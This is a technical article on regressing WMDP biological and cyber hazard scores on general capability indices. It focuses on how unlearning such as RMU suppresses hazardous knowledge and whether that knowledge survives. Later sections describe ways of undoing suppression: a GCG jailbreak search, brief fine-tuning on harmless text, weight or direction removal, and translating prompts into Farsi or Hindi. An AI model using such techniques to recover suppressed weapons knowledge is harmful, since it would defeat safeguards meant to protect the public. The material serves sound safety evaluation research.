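# Unlearned and data-filtered models in regressions of hazard scores on general capability

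## What a regression of hazard on capability measures

A language model that does well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning usually also does well on tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how a virus becomes more transmissible or how an intruder takes over a network. A hazard score is a model's result on a test of knowledge or skill that could help someone cause mass harm, scored so that higher means more hazardous. To describe the relationship with a regression, researchers plot each model's general capability on the horizontal axis and its hazard score on the vertical axis, then fit a line through the points. Most models land near the line. A few land far below it because somebody deliberately lowered their hazardous knowledge, either by training the finished model further until it stopped showing the knowledge (unlearning) or by removing text on the subject before pretraining (data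 filtering). Models treated in either way are called suppressed models.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), for example, tested two versions of 01.AI's open model Yi-34B in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The ordinary chat version scored 72.6% on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, and answered 75.3% of the benchmark's questions on biological hazards correctly. The other version had gone through RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. It scored nearly the same on MMLU, 70.6%, but only 30.7% on the hazard questions, where blind guessing earns 25%. Judging by MMLU alone, a reader would have expected both versions to score about 75% on the hazard questions. How a regression should treat the second model depends on what the two axes measure.

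### The hazard axis

The hazard questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it, with researchers from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI among the lead authors. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, count 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity. Because more than half the questions in a pooled WMDP score are about cybersecurity, it makes more sense to regress the three parts separately.

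Each part follows a threat model, an account of the steps an attacker would have to take. The biology questions cover the history of bioweapons, methods for reconstructing viruses, and published research on making pathogens more transmissible. The cyber questions cover the steps from scouting a target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in. The chemistry questions cover the steps from obtaining materials to deployment.

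Li and colleagues give the model each four-choice question without worked examples and count whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest probability as its answer. The test therefore takes little compute and makes it easy to compare models, including base models that haven't been trained for conversation.

The benchmark has "proxy" in its name because a public list of real weapon-making questions would help attackers. Its questions instead cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind. For instance, research on enhanced pathogens is a precursor to designing new viruses. A cyberweapon needs a payload and a trigger mechanism, so questions about those components stand in for questions about the whole weapon. Many questions look harmless on their own, such as which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing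 cells.

During development, experts flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. They ran one model on it, Zephyr-7B, before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, but it comes from a single small model, and both sets of questions came from the same writing process.

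### The capability axis

No single test measures general capability, so analysts combine the results of many into a capability index, which gives each model one number. This works because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of general benchmarks. For pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median is still 0.68.

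In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built an index of this kind and checked how closely scores on a range of safety tests, including WMDP, correlated with it. They started with a table of scores, the benchmark matrix *B*, where *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*. For their main results they used 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks, ranging from school maths problems to medical exam questions.

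They then standardised each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, so that every benchmark had mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one where the models score close together.

Next they extracted the first principal component. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, chosen so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could raise the variance by inflating them.) A model's capability score is its own weighted sum:

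capability scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Among the chat models, this capability score captured 70.8% of the variance across all twelve benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B −7.56. The units have no meaning outside the sample, because adding models changes the averages and therefore every score.

The last step compares the index with the hazard test through Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models. It ranks them by capability, ranks them again by hazard score, and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. For *n* models without ties, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

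ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Ren and colleagues report correlations of −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity. These are negative because the paper redefines every metric so that a higher score means a safer model, which reverses the WMDP score. If a higher score instead means a more hazardous model, the correlations are +0.875, +0.811 and +0.860. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, correlates with hazard about as strongly as the capability index does, at 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857.

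These correlations are high. The paper cites a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that try to measure the same thing. It also finds an average correlation of 67.5% between pairs of its own capability benchmarks. The second comparison makes WMDP's correlation look a little stronger than it is, because any test agrees better with an average of many tests than with another single test. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its own index, but only 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. By that standard, WMDP behaves like an ordinary capability benchmark with questions about dangerous subjects.

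The 2024 correlations have two limitations. They are rank correlations, so they don't give a slope or show how far models typically fall from a fitted line. The sample also ranges from a model with half a billion parameters to one of the largest open models of its day. Epoch AI points out that models far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises correlations. The correlations would probably be weaker in a sample of only recent, strong models.

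The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the index an analyst would most likely reach for now, and it does not use principal components. A plain principal component analysis needs a full table, whereas real tables are mostly gaps, since nobody runs old models on new tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows item response theory from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, with

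expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A Bayesian procedure estimates all the values together and attaches a 90% interval to each model. To enter, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method.

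SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has done the same for hazard. It says its 2026 Bio Capabilities Index uses "the same methodology" as Epoch's. The index combines results on several biosecurity-relevant benchmarks into one score, with tasks that include troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to operate lab machinery. Its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies. The index has an advantage over WMDP alone as a vertical axis because SecureBio can add harder tests as models master the old ones. It also tests practical work, not just factual recall.

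Regressing one such index on another can mislead, because the way the indices are scaled can fix the slope in advance. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general ECI, which contains almost none, to compute a separate Cyber ECI. It then rescales the result so that the two anchor models again score 130 and 150. Any line through those two anchors therefore has a slope of exactly 1, regardless of how cyber skill changed. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that these indices cannot show long-term trends in a domain. A regression of Cyber ECI on general ECI can still show which models sit above or below the line.

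### Evidence since 2024

More recent work is consistent with the 2024 correlations, though it mostly compares scores with release date rather than general capability. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers 27 models on eight biology tests, including the biology part of WMDP, over three years. On the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the best score rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

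SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* (2026) plots the Bio Capabilities Index over successive generations of models and finds a clear overall rise, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added refusals. A second chart plots biological capability against cyber capability, and SecureBio interprets it as a sign that biological capability will follow the path cyber capability has already taken.

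Release date is a rough substitute for capability. The two are strongly correlated across the field, but a small model and a flagship can come out in the same week. SecureBio also gives no correlation coefficient, so its charts support the direction of the 2024 result but don't show whether its figure of 0.875 is still current.

Some studies already contain the data for a proper regression. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for 18 models on twelve general benchmarks, and it also tested models for biological and chemical hazards. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its "yellow" warning zone for those hazards. However, its test of hazardous biological knowledge also measures how often models refuse, so an analyst would have to separate knowledge from refusal before using the score as a vertical axis.

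### Line, slope, residual and outlier

The fitted line turns a capability index into a predicted hazard score:

predicted hazard score = intercept + slope × capability index

The slope is how many points the predicted hazard score rises when the capability index goes up by one. The intercept is the predicted score at an index of zero, and it rarely means anything by itself. A residual is a model's actual hazard score minus its predicted one, so a model below the line has a negative residual. An outlier is a model whose residual is far larger, in either direction, than the other models'.

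Li and colleagues publish enough figures for a small worked example, using MMLU as a proxy for a capability index. A least-squares line (the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals) through their three unmodified models has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of 14.8. The fit excludes the unlearned Yi-34B.

| Model | MMLU | Biology hazard score | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
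| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 63.7 | 64.3 | −0.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 74.8 | 72.9 | +1.9 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 75.3 | 76.6 | −1.3 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 70.6 | 30.7 | 74.9 | −44.2 |

Three models are far too few for a real regression, and a line with two free parameters tends to fit three data points closely. Still, the contrast is clear, since the ordinary models lie within two points of the line and the unlearned model lies 44 points below it. Including the unlearned model in the fit would have pulled the line towards it and made its residual look smaller.

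A large residual means that a model's hazard score differs from the score predicted from its capability index. Suppression can cause this, but so can an index that misstates the model's capability. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field, so a model trained mainly for biology could land well above the line. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes benchmark scores as multidimensional and fits four skill axes instead of one. The residuals contain whatever a single index leaves out, along with noise and any effect of suppression.

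The true relationship is also curved. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so they follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against an index like the ECI, and its steepness depends on the test. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. A straight line approximates such a curve fairly well in the middle but poorly at the ends.

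### Weaknesses of WMDP as a vertical axis

The chance floor is the 25% that guessing earns on a four-choice test. A model that guesses at random on 1,273 questions will score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time. Weak models of quite different ability all score close to this floor. The floor also limits how far a suppressed model can fall below the regression line. If the line predicts 75%, the residual can hardly go below −50 points, and if it predicts 40%, the residual can hardly go below −15, however thorough the suppression. Comparing the raw residuals of a large and a small suppressed model can therefore amount to comparing their predicted scores.

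The practical floor may be higher than 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on the biology part. A model could pick up that habit from any multiple-choice material and look moderately hazardous while knowing nothing about pathogens. The same researchers trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the test, four points above the shortcut's score. The unlearned Yi-34B scored 30.7%, well below 46%. A model that merely lacked the facts could still gain by choosing the longest answer, so RMU may have disrupted more than the facts.

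O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology part. The first has 868 questions and leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the choices together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length. Either version makes a better vertical axis than the full set, provided that every model in the regression takes the same version.

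WMDP scores saturate among strong models, which have few questions left to get wrong. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scores around 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. By June 2025, Ho and Berg already described the test as largely saturated. Two strong models can now differ greatly in general capability but barely on WMDP, which flattens the line at the high-capability end.

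Newer biology tests are also becoming saturated. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to such tests for the research organisation RAND and found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, the ones that theory ties to real-world risk, and a saturated test does not measure those gains.

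Knowing hazardous facts is also different from being able to do harm. Ho and Berg think that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz and that the Virology Capabilities Test is considerably more informative about real risk. Even that test doesn't measure the hands-on skill or laboratory access needed to build a weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices because rising benchmark scores had left it unclear whether models actually help people without training.

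Because of the gap, high and low scores are not equally informative. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Ho and Berg take a similar view of biology benchmarks in general, treating poor results as reassuring and good results as ambiguous. That seems right for a model that scores low because it is small or old, but less obviously right for a suppressed model. Someone set out to lower that model's score, and an analyst cannot tell from a low score alone whether the knowledge was removed too.

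## How unlearning lowers a hazard score

RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024, makes a finished model unlearn a subject by changing the internal signals from which the model computes its predictions. An obvious alternative is to penalise the model for correctly predicting text on that subject. Researchers still use RMU as a baseline for newer methods.

### The RMU algorithm

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model so that its activations after one fairly early layer, ℓ, become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on other text.

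One of the two text collections used in training, the forget set, contains the knowledge to remove. For biology, Li and colleagues used the PubMed papers from which experts had written the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub by keyword, had Mixtral-8x7B rate each one from 0 to 10 for offensive detail, and kept those rated 9 or higher. RMU never trains on the test questions, but in biology it trains on the papers behind them, so the WMDP score may fall further than a score on questions written from other papers.

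The retain set contains knowledge the model should keep. The team built retain sets from harmless biology papers and ordinary programming text, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because closely related text could teach the model what it was supposed to unlearn. So they chose WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Before training starts, the algorithm draws a random direction *u*, a vector of length 1, and keeps it fixed from then on. Multiplying *u* by a constant *c* gives a target point, which is the same for every token of every hazardous text. The forget loss measures how far the activations are from that target:

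forget loss = average over forget texts of (1/*L*) Σₜ ‖*h*′(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the text, and *h*′(*t*) is the activation of token *t* at layer ℓ in the model being trained. The formula averages the squared distance between each token's activation and the target over all tokens and texts. As training lowers this average, the activations on hazardous text all move towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text is about.

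The length of the target matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the improvement came from making the activations larger, and that a random direction worked as well. Their experiments suggest that later layers process such large activations poorly. In Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grow sharply in size after about 200 training steps.

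The retain loss keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place:

retain loss = average over retain texts of (1/*L*) Σₜ ‖*h*′(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖²

This time the comparison is with *h*(*t*), the activation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is zero if nothing has changed on ordinary text, and it grows as the activations drift away from their old values. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

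total loss = forget loss + *α* · retain loss

A larger *α* protects general ability more strongly. The researchers tuned both constants for each model, using *c* = 6.5 and *α* = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, *c* = 300 and *α* = 350 for Yi-34B, and *c* = 300 and *α* = 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. To unlearn biology and cybersecurity together, they alternated between the two forget sets with each update.

Only layer ℓ and the two layers before it change. Layers after ℓ don't affect the activations at ℓ, so changing them would not lower the loss. Earlier layers do affect those activations, but updating three layers was enough, and leaving out the others saves memory. The team used layer 7 as ℓ in Zephyr and Mixtral and layer 15 in Yi. Within the three layers, they updated only the feed-forward blocks, where they believe a model stores knowledge. All other weights are the same as in the parent model, from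 which the unlearned version was made.

### The scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and tried three older methods on the smallest. The last column shows the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The other columns show percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 63.7 | 44.0 | 7.33 |
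| after LLMU | 44.7 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 1.00 |
| after SCRUB | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 1.43 |
| after SSD | 40.7 | 50.2 | 35.0 | 5.48 |
| after RMU | 57.1 | 31.2 | 28.2 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 75.3 | 49.7 | 7.65 |
| after RMU | 70.6 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 74.8 | 52.0 | 8.30 |
| after RMU | 67.1 | 34.0 | 30.8 | 8.17 |

Unlearning lowered Yi-34B's score by 44.6 points on the biology questions and 2.0 points on MMLU. On a plot with MMLU on the horizontal axis, the model therefore drops almost vertically. Its MMLU score changed little because most of the test's 57 subjects have nothing to do with viruses or hacking, and the retain loss keeps the model's processing of such subjects almost unchanged.

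The cyber score fell by only 20.7 points, but it had less far to fall. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, use a measure that allows for this. They divide the loss by the distance between the parent model's score and the chance floor:

share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

By this measure, RMU removed 89% of Yi-34B's above-chance score in biology and 84% in cybersecurity. The figures are 84% and 83% for Zephyr, and 82% and 79% for Mixtral. The share removed is similar in both subjects, even though the raw drop is roughly twice as large in biology.

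The older methods had quite different effects on Zephyr. LLMU lowered its MMLU score by 13.4 points and its biology score by only 4.2, and left it barely able to hold a conversation. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, lowered the MMLU score by 17.4 points and the biology score by 13.5. Extending the line through the three unmodified models down to the SSD model's MMLU score of 40.7 predicts a biology score within a point of its actual one. An unlearned model can therefore fall on the regression line if the unlearning damaged everything else as well. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, since SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers and the team had to adapt them.

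### Damage to neighbouring subjects

RMU lowers the overall MMLU score only slightly, but it greatly lowers scores in the two subjects closest to the forget sets. The chemistry row below shows the hazard score on WMDP's chemistry part, and the other rows show MMLU subjects.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
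| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |

After RMU, Zephyr and Yi do no better than guessing on introductory virology, although most of that subject is harmless. They keep nearly all their accuracy on college biology. Li and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the retain set, WikiText, which does little to help the training distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. RMU was also imprecise when they used it to remove law from Zephyr. Accuracy on the target subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

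*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) found a similar pattern inside a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights on three kinds of text. RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.24% on general text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose roughly ten-thousandfold on the forget set and a hundredfold on the harmless text from the same fields, but stayed the same on general text. The paper classes RMU as "partially localized" on this model because sensitivity changed more on the forget set than on the harmless text from the same fields. However, the margins of error for those two changes overlap, so the evidence for even partial precision is weak.

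These losses also lower the model's general capability score, which is the horizontal axis of the regression. If MMLU weighted its 57 subjects equally, virology and computer security alone would account for about 1.3 of the 2.0 points that Yi-34B lost. A capability index with a larger share of biology or security tests would lower the model's capability score further. Its predicted hazard score would then be lower and its residual smaller, with no change in its knowledge of weapons.

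The chemistry score hardly moved because Li and colleagues did not try to lower it. They were unsure that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to general ability. A model treated with RMU is therefore an outlier in regressions of the biology and cyber scores but not the chemistry score, so an analyst has to label suppressed models separately for each hazard.

### Probes and attacks

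A low score could mean that the model still computes the right answer internally but fails to output it. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick the correct option from the model's activations. They trained probes at every layer on half of the biology and cyber questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

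The test does not fully support that conclusion. The layers before the edited ones are the same as in the parent model, so a probe there can find only what it would have found before unlearning. The later layers receive scrambled input, so a probe there would fail even if their weights still stored the facts. The result does show that the answer is not easy to read from the activations while the model processes the question, which rules out the possibility that the model computes the answer but does not output it.

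The team also tried to break the model with GCG, an automated search for a nonsense string that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. They used one biology prompt and one cyber prompt. The original Yi-34B complied after fewer than 50 search steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an A100 chip. The difference is large, but two prompts are a small sample.

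Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because the training changes only three layers. Their retraining experiment supports that reading, since further training on hacking text restored the cyber score.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Many newer methods still combine a forget loss with a retain loss but apply the forget loss elsewhere. One family works on the model's predictions. Its simplest member, gradient ascent, increases the model's error on the forget set without limit and usually wrecks the model. WGA and SatImp, both from 2025, give less weight to words the model has already forgotten. PDU, also from 2025, flattens the model's output on hazardous text and treats good performance on the retain set as a constraint. Another family still works on activations. ReVa, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes as a variant of RMU, replaces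 the random direction with one that represents refusal. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows changes only along directions that activations on the retain set barely use, and puts the whole edit in an adapter, an added module whose removal restores the parent model. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) applies a similar restriction while training the model towards safe answers. It lowered one model's biology score from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5% and the neighbouring MMLU subjects lost only one point.

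Jin and colleagues' method, REX, also changes the architecture. It is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text, and then deletes the new ones. On Qwen3.5, deletion alone lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and a light round of RMU then lowered it to 32.4%, so RMU accounts for more than half of the drop. With the new experts put back, the same model scores 80.8%, so a single training run can produce two very different points on the plot. The table gives the biology hazard score followed by MMLU for REX and some of the methods the team compared it with.

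| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 / 82.4 | 83.4 / 85.0 | 78.9 / 74.3 |
| Gradient difference (ascent plus a retain loss) | 81.0 / 81.2 | 66.9 / 82.5 | 28.6 / 70.7 |
| PDU | 47.8 / 78.2 | 54.8 / 83.8 | 69.4 / 73.3 |
| RMU | 44.1 / 82.4 | 37.4 / 84.3 | 29.2 / 70.0 |
| REX | 32.4 / 77.2 | 29.6 / 81.0 | 33.6 / 68.7 |

The same unlearning method can give very different results. Gradient difference barely affected Qwen3.5 but took Gemma 4 almost to chance. RMU left Zephyr with 57.1% on MMLU in the original paper, but only 49.4% when Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Distinguishable Deletion*. In the null-space study, RMU reduced a model with similar starting scores to 23.0%, below chance. Tuning probably explains much of this variation. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the training loss can keep improving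 while the balance between forgetting and retention improves and then worsens, so the loss does not show when to stop. MMLU can also miss serious damage. When Jin and colleagues used gradient difference to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, MMLU fell only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 85.8% to zero. On a plot of hazard against capability, that model would sit almost directly below its parent if capability were measured by MMLU alone, but far to the left if the capability index included maths.

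## Whether unlearned knowledge is still in the model

A model with a low hazard score may have lost the facts, or it may still store them in its weights but be unable to turn them into answers. Researchers can often tell which by training the model a little further and checking whether its score recovers. The recovered answers could come from the retraining text, better guessing, or the model's weights. To rule out the text, researchers retrain on material that does not contain the answers. To measure how much guessing can improve, they give the same retraining to a model that never knew the answers. If guessing cannot explain the recovery, the answers were still in the weights before retraining.

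Li and colleagues' retraining experiment doesn't meet this standard. Retraining on hacking text restored their model's cyber score, but it may have taught the model the answers afresh. Even a fast recovery doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model, unless someone also measures how long a model takes to learn the same facts for the first time.

### Testing on facts the retraining left out

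A cleaner design comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They begin by defining removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the model's weights after its original training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

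*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and the model had trained on text giving that year. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights would look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

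No one can measure this quantity directly, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They collect facts that give no help in guessing one another and divide them at random into five parts. They unlearn all five, retrain the model on four, and test it on the fifth. The retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it cannot teach the facts in the fifth part. As a control, the original model gets the same retraining and the same test:

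recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into categories with little in common, and a version of WMDP without its overlapping or skill-based questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

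Retraining still recovered most of the dates when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why the facts survived.

The results were different for facts the model learned after pretraining. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, probably because fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Studies that unlearn invented facts may therefore overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

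Deeb and Roger also used the birthdays to check the test itself in two ways. First, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the rest after training on four fifths of them, so knowing some birthdays helps little with the others. Second, they built a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on others brought it back to 83%.

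### Correcting the recovery rate for chance

A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because both accuracies in the ratio include points that a model would get by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. The unlearned model then scores 0.88 × 70 = 61.6%. On a four-choice test, guessing scores 25%, so the original model is 45 points above chance and the unlearned model is 36.6 points above it. The surviving share is 36.6 / 45, or 81%.

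With *R* for the recovery rate and *A* for the original model's accuracy in per cent after retraining, the correction is

corrected recovery = (*R* · *A* − 25) / (*A* − 25) = 1 − (1 − *R*) · *A* / (*A* − 25)

The second form shows that the missing share grows by a factor of *A* / (*A* − 25). That factor is 1.56 when the original scores 70% and 2 when it scores 50%, which is roughly Yi-34B's score on the cyber questions. Doubling the missing share lowers a raw rate of 88% to 76%.

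The distortion is worst when little knowledge has survived. If the original model scores 70%, a model that has lost all the knowledge and guesses will still have a raw recovery rate of 36%. The rates below 35% for invented birthdays probably mean that almost no knowledge was recovered. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, the unlearned model scored at most about 35%, barely more than the model that was never trained on them.

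### Retraining on harmless text

Another way to keep the answers out of the retraining is to use text on other subjects. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did this with the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology part and the RMU version 29.9%. After fine-tuning on just ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, it scored 61.6%. The share of the lost accuracy that returned is

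(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 = 92%

The team gave the same ten-example treatment to two other versions of Zephyr. The first had been unlearned with NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains the model away from chosen answers. Its score rose from 29.5% to 52.7%, recovering 66% of what it had lost. The second had only been trained to refuse hazardous questions, using a standard safety-training method called DPO. Its score rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, recovering 80% of what it had lost. RMU was therefore easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training, which does not aim to remove knowledge. With 1,000 retain examples, all three models recovered fully.

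Łucki and colleagues did not retrain the original model as a control, but two of their other results involved no training. When they removed certain directions from the RMU model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights, it scored 64.7%, slightly above the original model. When they instead deleted 0.9% of its weights, a change that cannot add facts to a model, it scored 54.0%.

They also tried to read the answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers and got no more than 31.8%. Li and colleagues' probes had failed similarly, yet this model plainly still had the information.

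In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU, an older method built on gradient ascent, on two models. They then retrained the unlearned models on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages. Each cell below gives a model's WMDP score before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining.

| Model and method | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 → 18.5 → 66.2 | 42.0 → 14.3 → 41.8 |
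| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 → 14.6 → 65.7 | 42.0 → 10.6 → 41.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0 → 3.0 → 72.7 | 46.6 → 1.0 → 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0 → 10.8 → 72.0 | 46.6 → 6.0 → 46.8 |

Every retrained score is within two points of the original.

The middle scores are far below 25% because the unlearned models often gave no valid answer, and Doshi and Stickland counted that as wrong. Łucki and colleagues instead took whichever letter the model gave the highest probability. Both teams tested the same public RMU version of Zephyr, which scored 14.6% under Doshi and Stickland's rule and 29.9% under Łucki and colleagues' rule. Mixing published scores that use different rules in one regression could therefore shift a suppressed model's residual by about 15 points.

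The scoring rule also explains why the paper reports that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. The largest gain came from translating the cyber questions into Farsi, which raised one model's accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below chance. The translation mostly got the model to give an answer at all. Prompting did bring out some knowledge in a few cases. For example, Llama 3 8B after LLMU reached 37.4% on biology questions in Hindi.

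### Eight unlearning methods compared

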